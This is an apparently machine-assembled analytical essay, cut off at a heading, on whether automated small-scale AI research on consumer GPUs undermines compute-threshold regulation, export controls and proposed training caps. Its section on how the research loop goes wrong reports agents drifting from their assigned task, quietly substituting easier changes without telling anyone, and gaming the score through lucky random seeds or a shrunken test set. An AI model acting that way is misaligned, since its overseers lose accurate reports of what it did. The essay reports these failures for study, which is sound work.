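# Does small-scale automated research on consumer hardware undermine compute-based governance?

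## The claim, and the ideas needed to judge it

Compute-based governance means deciding which AI models to regulate by how much computation developers used to train them. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, under which regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and protect it against theft and intrusion.

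The claim against such rules is that one person with a gaming graphics card can find useful training methods, and that such methods keep cutting the computation a given ability requires. On this view, dangerous abilities will eventually appear in models trained with too little computation for the rules to cover, without anyone breaking a law or smuggling a chip. The claim became topical in March 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program called autoresearch. With it, an AI agent runs about a hundred training experiments overnight on a single card, according to Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*.

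The concern that better methods will undermine compute thresholds predates the program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes better methods as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based regulation, and cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler (2024), who defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that better methods weaken the link between compute and risk, but they expect this to happen gradually. They want thresholds used only as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. Automated research on home machines would add a new source of better methods, and whether that source matters is a narrower question than whether thresholds become less useful over time.

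### Training and what it costs

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training sets the parameters. For a language model, the computer predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A full run repeats this for trillions of fragments. Developers then refine the model in a further stage, post-training, but the first stage, pre-training, has usually taken most of the computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

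A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, whereas a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, it would take about a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

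In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of runs of these sizes. He assumed they used Nvidia's H100, then the company's newest data-centre chip, at 40 per cent of its rated speed and $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $7 million, or some $10 million allowing for bugs and failed runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost ten times as much. A single H100 would need almost 400 years for the smaller run, and a gaming card, which is slower, would need longer.

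### Gaming cards and data-centre chips

An accelerator is a chip that does many of these operations in parallel, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia sells GPUs to gamers and to data centres, and its current chips for both share one basic architecture, Blackwell, as NVIDIA (2025) showed in conference slides. The chips differ in how much of each resource they provide. The figures below come from NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page for its top gaming card, TechPowerUp's *MSI GeForce RTX 5090 Suprim SOC Review*, and NVIDIA's description of its Blackwell Ultra data-centre chip.

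| | RTX 5090 (gaming) | H100 (data centre) | Blackwell Ultra (data centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers, trillion operations a second | 3,352 | no 4-bit mode | 20,000 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

The speeds in the top row overstate the training performance of both Blackwell chips, because they assume very low-precision numbers and a method of skipping zeros that developers seldom use in training. The assumptions are the same for both chips, so the speeds can still be compared, and the ratio is about six to one.

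A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the chip must also store intermediate results and a record of the corrections to each parameter. Bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units, and a fast chip with slow memory spends much of its time idle. Rubin, the newest generation of data-centre chips, raises bandwidth again, to about 22 TB/s according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

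The links between chips matter once a model is too large for one chip, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia's data-centre chips do this over a dedicated connection, NVLink, which joins 72 of them in a single rack. The gaming card has only the ordinary slot that plugs it into a PC, which has a fourteenth of the capacity. A hobbyist's chip is therefore behind a data-centre chip by a factor of roughly four to fourteen, depending on the measure. The gap in the number of chips is far larger, at one against tens of thousands.

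### How methods stand in for compute

Researchers track training by a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Validation loss is the same measure on text that the model did not see in training, so that memorising earns it nothing. Loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, where C is training compute in FLOP:

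L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because human text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks by about 30 per cent with each tenfold increase in C. At 10^20 FLOP the formula gives a loss of 2.55, which is equivalent to guessing the next fragment of text from about 13 equally likely options. At 10^25 FLOP the loss is 1.84, equivalent to about six options. Loss is an imperfect guide to capability, since a drop of a few hundredths can accompany a large change in what a model can do, or no useful change at all. But across model generations, capability has risen as loss has fallen, and the two have tracked each other closely enough for regulators to rely on the connection.

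The curve holds for one set of methods. With a better architecture, better data or a better rule for adjusting the parameters, a developer can reach the same loss with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and a compute multiplier, m, measures the size of a gain. A method with m = 2 replaces C with 2C in the formula, so a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP matches what used to take 10^25. A legal threshold counts only C, so a developer with a better method can reach the same loss with a run that falls below the threshold.

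The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, with the biggest now probably past 10^26 FLOP, and that better methods make training two to six times more efficient each year. Its example of better methods is OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and still beats it on a range of tests. Hardware is also getting cheaper, but more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, compared with a yearly gain of about three times from methods. Cheaper chips reduce only the cost of reaching a compute threshold, whereas better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, which is why they are a problem for rules written in FLOP.

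### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case that home research undermines compute-based rules has five premises.

1. Automated experiments on consumer hardware find real improvements in training methods.
2. Improvements found on small models hold on large ones.
3. They let someone below the threshold reach a capability of concern, such as automated hacking.
4. They add something that the large laboratories' own research would not have supplied anyway.
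5. Regulators cannot adjust the rules in time.

"Real" in premise 1 excludes lucky runs and settings that happen to suit one GPU. Serious research has been done on small machines, so limited computing power alone is not a reason to reject the premise. Barnett (2025) notes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the inventors of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight GPUs. Together, the eight GPUs performed about 85 trillion operations a second, roughly a quarter of the rated speed of a single A100.

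Premise 2 is about whether m stays the same as C grows. A change that halves the compute a tiny model needs may do nothing for a model a million times larger, and an overnight experiment at home measures only the effect on the tiny model. Barnett similarly cautions that checking a published innovation at full scale may take far more compute than its inventors used.

In premise 3, "below the threshold" covers both a student with one graphics card and a company that has just spent $6 million on a training run. If a method reduces the compute needed for a dangerous capability from 10^26 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the company can develop that capability while staying below the European threshold, but the student still has far too little compute.

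Enthusiasts and alarmed commentators leave out premise 4 more often than the other premises. Large laboratories look for the same improvements with many more chips, and they also benefit from the automation that helps a hobbyist. A hobbyist's discovery changes little if a laboratory would have found the same trick that month, but publishing it could matter a great deal if the laboratory would have kept it secret. The premise therefore depends on timing and secrecy as well as on who is better at finding improvements.

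On premise 5, a regulator can lower a threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that it is not obvious whether to lower it or raise it. Better methods are a reason to lower it. But better methods and cheaper chips also let more developers, including smaller ones, reach any fixed threshold, which makes oversight more expensive and its burdens harder to justify.

### Three claims that people run together

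Much of the disagreement on this subject comes from treating three different predictions as one. The predictions depend on different premises, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

In the most dramatic version of the claim, a hobbyist trains a dangerous model at home. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies this as the point at which compute-based governance would probably become infeasible. The hobbyist could use published methods, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model would first have to fall enormously. On Clark's assumptions, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 nearly 400 years. If methods became three times as efficient every year, and the gains applied fully to small runs, then after about five and a half years one H100 could achieve the same result in a year. Both are big assumptions. Frontier training runs have also already passed 10^25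 FLOP, so the calculation does not predict when a hobbyist could train a dangerous model, though it does show that the idea is not absurd.

People who confuse training a model with running one sometimes think this has already happened. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in data up to August 2025 that a single top gaming card can run models that match the best of six to twelve months earlier. It warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to the tests. Companies with data centres trained those models and published the parameters for anyone to download. Fine-tuning such an open-weight model, which means giving it a short extra round of training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A hobbyist who does this may well create a hazard, but that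 hazard doesn't depend on discoveries made at home.

In the second prediction, hobbyists discover methods on home machines, and other people use them in a dangerous training run elsewhere, perhaps at a firm with a few million dollars and no wish to deal with regulators. This is the version that autoresearch makes newly plausible, and it needs all five premises. It fails if the gains vanish at scale or if the laboratories would have published the methods anyway.

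The last prediction is that thresholds lose their meaning regardless of who makes the discoveries. This doesn't depend on premises 1, 2 or 4. It requires only that methods from any source bring the training compute needed for a capability of concern below the threshold before regulators respond. Some ways of getting under the threshold need no advance in pre-training. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or let a finished model compute for longer on each question, and a threshold on training compute captures neither very well.

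Gundlach and colleagues make the most ambitious version of this prediction. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Better chips and methods multiply the effective compute a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year, so the small developer's effective compute grows at that rate and the leader's grows by a factor of about 14. The leader's advantage in compute keeps growing, but under the scaling law each further multiplication of compute reduces loss by less, so the difference in loss between their models widens for a while and then shrinks. With the paper's numbers, the difference peaks a little over three years after $1,000 last bought a state-of-the-art model. With an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

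The result supports the claim less than it appears to. It assumes that both developers are learning to predict the same fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and machine-generated training data, which now drive much of the progress. Their check on real models, which used parameter counts as a proxy for compute, was inconclusive, and if anything the gap between small and large models stayed constant or grew. Convergence also concerns only how far the small developer trails the leader, whereas a regulator needs to know whether a model below the compute threshold is dangerous in absolute terms. The threshold fails when such a model appears, which can happen while the leader is still far ahead.

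Still, if thresholds are becoming less meaningful in this general way, hobbyists contribute little to the problem. If every home experiment stopped tomorrow, laboratories, universities and open-source developers would publish as before, and the statutory threshold would keep losing meaning at nearly the same rate.

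## What compute-based governance controls

A government can use compute to govern AI in three ways. It can set a threshold above which a developer has certain duties, such as reporting and testing its model. It can cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Or it can restrict who may buy, hold or rent chips. The compute thresholds in American and European law all trigger duties. Caps exist only in proposals, and chip controls exist mainly as American export rules. A better training method weakens all three, but some take a much larger improvement to weaken than others.

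### Thresholds that trigger duties

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more computation than that, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model on the market at the time had been trained with that much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model to exceed the threshold according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

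California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine sets of rules, a developer must publish a safety plan, assess whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and act on the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

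New York's RAISE Act originally covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if the compute had cost at least $100 million, with a separate rule for distilled models that had cost at least $5 million. CSIS traces the second rule to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, which removed New York's only rule for strong models that cost little to make. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition and also requires outside audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states had enacted their laws by October 2026. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would write the same compute threshold into federal law.

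The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk, but a developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which brings the same duties. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51(3) of the AI Act lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. A lower tier starts at 10^23 FLOP and requires only technical documentation and a copyright policy.

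The Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward a model's total compute, so a developer who trains a small model on a stronger one's outputs has to include the compute that produced those outputs. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe only pre-training, and that developers fine-tune models too often for anyone to measure every version. In practice, regulators rely on the developer's reported total. No jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a dishonest developer could misreport a training run much more easily than invent a better training method.

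Few models have crossed these thresholds. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are minimums because developers publish little about their training runs. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The thresholds may therefore cover many more models than legislators intended, even as better methods let some dangerous models stay below them.

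A discovery made on consumer hardware defeats this type of threshold only if it brings the compute for a dangerous capability below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and somebody then uses it in a run that stays below the threshold. A large laboratory has little reason to stay below. If a method halves the compute it needs, the laboratory can keep its runs the same size, still above the threshold, and get a better model. The method is more useful for avoiding regulation if the developer is a small firm that could not afford a run above the threshold anyway.

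In the United States, a small firm gains little from staying below the compute threshold. If its revenue is under $500 million, it avoids the strictest duties however much compute it uses, even if investors fund a $70 million training run of 10^26 FLOP. The European rule has no revenue test, so a firm there would benefit from staying below the threshold, at least until the AI Office noticed the model and designated it.

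### The dispute over what a threshold is for

Whether such an escape counts as a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, treats thresholds as predictions of risk and argues that they predict it badly. She points out that neither the American order nor the European Act justified the number it chose. Some known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private training data, grow with model size but appear far below 10^25 FLOP. Much of the recent progress also comes from data quality, tuning after pre-training, and extra computation at the time of use, and a count of training FLOP excludes computation at the time of use.

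Her most striking evidence is that some small models beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many. Aya 23 8B also easily outperforms BLOOM 176B. On a public leaderboard of open models, it became more common over two years for large models to score below the best small ones.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they count parameters. Training compute also depends on the amount of text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. The examples show that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, but they don't show how well compute predicts it. Hooker's other point, that the relation between compute and performance changes too fast for a fixed threshold, doesn't depend on these examples, and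 the yearly gains in training efficiency support it.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, but each only loosely. They defend using compute because a regulator needs a number that a developer can easily calculate before training starts, and that an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check without seeing the code or data. Capability tests measure danger better, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

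Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The EU's Digital Services Act applies extra scrutiny to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to trigger notification, testing and perhaps a few precautions that regulators can later drop. The test results would then determine which safety measures the developer has to keep.

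This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the tests that follow will clear them. It is a much weaker answer when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because no tests follow to correct the mistake. The worry about home research is entirely about missed models. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts compute without a better method gets a weaker model. Better methods do let developers stay below the threshold without weakening the model, but if they arrive as gradually as Heim and Koessler expect, regulators will have time to adjust the threshold.

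Governor Newsom raised the same objection when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. One version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose a remedy to the legislature if smaller developers became a serious danger, but legislators dropped that provision. California therefore has nothing like the European power to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

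### Caps on training

A cap has a harder job than a threshold that triggers duties, because it protects people only if everything permitted below it stays safe. The strictest detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would risk human extinction. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has these limits:

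- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first check the training code.
- Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

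Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The cap of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the compute used to train some existing models, including DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. The researchers chose this cap partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for the treaty.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the compute thresholds from rival proposals. One would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while two others would require a licence from 10^25 and ban training above 10^27. This disagreement over what to forbid reflects how little anyone knows about the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

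The table below puts the treaty's limits and the statutory thresholds on one scale. The costs and the last column use Clark's assumptions about H100s, with the last column adjusted for the speed of the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The adjustment uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure from export law that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, or 0.42 of an H100's, without the zero-skipping that inflates its advertised speed.

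| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule that begins there | Cost of renting H100s | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | $7,000 | 11 months |
| 10^23 | EU: documentation and copyright policy. Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models | $70,000 | 9 years |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty: ban on training | $700,000 | 94 years |
| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk | $7 million | 940 years |
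| 10^26 | California, New York, Illinois and the House draft | $70 million | 9,400 years |

The times are based only on arithmetic speed. The card's 32 GB of memory would make the larger runs impractical no matter how long the owner waited.

A night of autoresearch on such a card uses roughly 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. The treaty's hardware limits would not affect a hobbyist either, since it would take 38 of these cards in one cluster to exceed the equivalent of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues set the lower limits so that people with ordinary equipment would not break the rules by accident.

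In their proposal, Scher and colleagues treat what hobbyists might discover as a more serious threat than the statutes do. They expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year if research continues. On that trend, they write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and they doubt that anyone could monitor home computers or should try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

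The proposed treaty would therefore restrict research as well as training. It would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence, and its technical body would keep a list of approved methods. Developers could use only those methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so they could not lawfully use a hobbyist's new method in such a run until the body approved it. An agent that improves architectures and training rules overnight is doing the sort of work the research restrictions are aimed at, even if it uses little electricity.

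Without the research ban, any fixed compute cap would become less effective as methods improve. For an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP to match what took 10^24 when the treaty began, methods would have to become a hundred times more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, that would take a little over four years, and matching an old run of 10^25 would take a little over six. Both figures assume that the gains apply fully to small runs. Improvements multiply, so a hobbyist's discovery would not have to achieve all of this alone, but a single discovery worth a few per cent would bring the date forward by only days or weeks.

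### Control of the chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules define restricted chips by performance, so they can cover consumer gaming cards. A revision in October 2023 exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but only if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 4,800. Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, exceeded that limit, so the company produced a slower version for China. The RTX 5090, with a TPP of about 6,700, exceeds it too. The rules control where cards may be exported but don't limit the experiments that an owner in California or Berlin runs on them.

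Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could still rent them in another country. That month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the shipment restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that work together as one system count as one data centre.

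The same rule extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It also formally abolishes the Biden administration's January 2025 export category for AI model parameters. The change leaves the government more dependent on controlling hardware.

The limit of twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s or 1,800 RTX 5090s, far more than any hobbyist has. Under Clark's assumptions, a Chinese customer renting just under that amount could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months. If better methods halved the compute needed, the run would take a little over three months. Published improvements therefore let such customers do more with the computing power the rule still allows. But they also help American companies, and the export rules aim to keep China behind those companies, so a discovery that helps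 both sides equally does not obviously defeat the policy.

Chip controls are harder to use for enforcing a cap, because inspectors then have to find every cluster large enough to break it. New chips are easier to find than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators use, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

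Larger hidden data centres are easier to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. An image classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite images but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier, though a state trying to hide a site may make their job harder.

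These sizes indicate how much more efficient training methods would have to become for a run to escape the inspectors. On Clark's assumptions, 10,000 H100s would take about five months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If methods became ten times as efficient, 1,000 H100s could produce the same model in the same time, in a building that satellites would probably miss. Even if the model fit on one RTX 5090, methods would have to become about 24,000 times as efficient for that card to match them, which would take nine years at a threefold gain each year. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, but they expect such cards to become usable for larger runs as hardware improves and training methods need less bandwidth between chips. Well before a single card was enough, inspectors would have to worry about organisations with a few hundred or a thousand data-centre chips,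 and those organisations could use a hobbyist's published method as easily as anyone else's.

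## How an AI agent does research on one machine

The first premise is that automated experiments on consumer hardware find real improvements in training methods. Most of the evidence comes from *autoresearch*, a small program that Karpathy (2026) published, and from people who ran it on their own machines.

### The loop

Autoresearch has three files that matter:

- prepare.py downloads the training text and contains the code that scores each model. It stays fixed.
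- train.py defines a small language model and trains it, in about 630 lines of code. The agent may rewrite any of it, including the architecture, the size of the model and the rule for adjusting the parameters.
- program.md tells the agent in plain English what to try and what to leave alone. This is the file that the human edits.

The user opens a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex, and tells it to read program.md. The agent then repeats one cycle until somebody stops it:

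1. It reads the current training code and the results so far, and picks a change.
2. It edits train.py and saves the new version.
3. The computer trains a fresh model for exactly five minutes.
4. The scoring code tests the model on text it has not seen.
5. If the score is better, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version.

This gives about 12 experiments an hour. The score is validation loss measured in bits per byte. A byte is roughly one character of English, and a score of 1.0 means that the model's uncertainty about the next character is, on average, equal to that of a fair coin flip. The unit doesn't depend on how a model splits text into fragments, so the agent can't improve its score just by changing the split.

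The five-minute limit allows a fair comparison between large and small models, but only on the same machine. Karpathy points out that the loop finds the best model for a particular computer in that time, so users with different hardware can't compare results.

### What Karpathy's agent found

In a run that Tan reproduces as a chart, the agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. Most of them altered a number. For example, the agent halved the amount of text the model processes between adjustments and changed several learning rates, which set how large each adjustment is. A few changes altered the design, such as adding a ninth layer and shortening the stretch of earlier text that most layers use.

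In a longer, two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11 per cent faster (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). The public *Leaderboard* of nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chat models, tracks how quickly eight H100s can train a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. It shows that the agent's changes cut that time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a compute multiplier of about 1.12. If methods in general improve threefold a year, this multiplier is worth about five weeks of progress, provided that it also holds for large models.

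Identical training runs give different results, but the gain was too large to be luck. When Karpathy trained the previous record-holder seven times, three of the models fell short of GPT-2. The version with the agent's changes trained on about 8 per cent less text, and its average test score over five runs was higher than the best of those seven.

A human contributor had made a bigger difference a few days earlier. The record fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because a user called ddudek found a better collection of training text. An agent running the published version of autoresearch could not have done this, because it can change only the training code and not the data.

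Karpathy tested the published program on an H100, which is not consumer hardware, and the record runs used eight of them. Red Hat (2026), a software company, repeated the experiment on its own H100s. The agent made 198 attempts without human help, kept 29 changes and improved the score by 2.3 per cent. But an H100 is not hard to rent for a night. Eight hours cost $16 at the $2 an hour that Clark assumed, so the research in premise 1 doesn't require owning a graphics card.

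### Gaming cards and laptops

Users soon adapted the program to cheaper machines. A Windows version, *autoresearch-win-rtx* (2026), supports gaming cards from older models with 8 GB of memory up to the RTX 5090. The most detailed account of such a run is on The New Guard, a technology blog whose writer used a laptop with the mobile version of the RTX 5090 and 24 GB of memory. One component of Karpathy's code did not work on the card, and replacing it took about 20 lines. The model also had to be cut from 50 million parameters to 11.5 million.

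Over two sessions, the agent ran 127 experiments and found eight lasting improvements, which lowered the score from 1.1396 to 1.0985, or 3.6 per cent. This was a larger percentage improvement than Red Hat's, probably because Karpathy had chosen the original settings for an H100, so there was more to correct on a laptop. The laptop's final model was still clearly worse than the one an H100 produces before the agent makes any changes, which scores about 0.998.

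All eight changes helped the model learn faster within five minutes. The agent made the layers wider, raised the learning rates, and limited most layers to the previous 256 fragments of text instead of 1,024. The last change reduced the computation in each step, so the laptop could fit more steps into the time. None of the eight was a new idea. The agent also tested removing each existing component. It found that Muon, a human-invented rule for adjusting parameters, improved the result by 0.171, about four times as much as all the agent's discoveries combined.

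Other home results are harder to judge. For smaller computers such as MacBooks, Karpathy recommends training on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-4, because small models can do reasonably well on such narrow material. Scores on those stories can't be compared with scores on broader text. In *Non-record*, ivanontech used the loop on one RTX 4090 to tune an entry for Parameter Golf, a contest for very small language models, and submitted it outside the record competition.

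So agents on consumer machines find improvements that chance doesn't explain, but so far these are mostly the right settings for the particular machine. This only weakly satisfies the premise, because a frontier developer has no use for the ideal learning rate of an 11-million-parameter model on a laptop.

### How the loop goes wrong

A five-minute test favors changes that speed up early training. In a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one user asked what would happen if the agent adopted a shortcut that speeds up the first five minutes but then stops the model from improving further. Another suggested extrapolating each run's learning curve and occasionally giving discarded ideas more time. A hobbyist's loop is just as likely to make the opposite error and discard a method that would have been valuable elsewhere. The New Guard's agent, for example, rejected SwiGLU, a component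 that many large models use, because it did worse on the laptop.

A more general problem is that the loop can keep a useless change because it scored well by chance. Suppose that an agent tries a hundred changes that do nothing, so the score varies only at random. The second run has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of being the best so far, and so on. These chances add up to about four, so the loop would keep about four useless changes on average. Karpathy's agent kept 15 out of 83, which is too many for luck alone, but it's impossible to tell from the count which of the 15 were lucky.

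A lucky score also becomes the score that every later change has to beat, so the loop may reject real improvements because they fall short of a result that the current version could not repeat. A version selected for its high score tends to look better than it is, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) investigates this effect in loops that rewrite a model's instructions.

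After about 60 experiments with almost no progress, The New Guard's agent ran the same code with a different random starting point and found that scores varied by about 0.005 either way. Most of its recent gains were smaller than that, yet it then kept a change worth only 0.003. The total improvement of 0.041 is much larger than this variation.

A simple remedy is to measure the random variation first, then rerun any change that seems to help from other random starting points. The improvement is credited only if it clearly exceeds the variation. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which works on spacecraft control, does this. Three repeats of each of Karpathy's 15 kept changes would have taken less than four hours, so a careful hobbyist could do the same.

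The keep-or-discard rule also leads agents to favour small, safe changes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image-recognition model on a university cluster. It ran about a hundred experiments over ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. One early idea produced about 80 per cent of the accuracy gained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Dozens of experiments then achieved little, until the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and allowed it to make larger changes to the code.

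Safdar and Saadeldin blame the rule more than the agent. The rule discards any idea that makes the model worse on its own, even if it would help in combination with another, so the agent can only improve its current version in small steps. They studied one agent on one problem and changed several things at once, but users of autoresearch have seen the same thing. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented computers, gave an agent 16 data-centre GPUs, and it began to test combinations of settings side by side. In eight hours it ran about 910 experiments and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. It reached a given score nine times as fast as an agent with one GPU, but with 16 times the hardware, so it used nearly twice as many GPU-hours.

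Agents also drift from their assigned task. *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), by the chip company Cerebras, describes an agent left running overnight to fit a very large model into less memory. By morning the agent was testing how much of the model it could switch off without losing accuracy, using a method that saved no memory. Its notes on this side project then misled later experiments. The New Guard's agent drifted in a way that was harder to catch. Twice it planned an ambitious change to the architecture, saw how complicated the code would be, and adjusted some settings instead without telling anyone. The writer found out by reading the transcript.

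Finally, an agent can raise the score without improving the model. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists two known tricks: trying random starting points until one happens to score well, and shrinking the set of test questions. Autoresearch puts the scoring code off limits, which prevents the second trick as long as the agent obeys, but the agent can still try random starting points.

These faults waste hobbyists' time and put many doubtful findings online. They are much less of a problem for a developer with more hardware who wants to use the results, because the developer can retest the most promising ones and ignore the rest.

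### Is it just AutoML?

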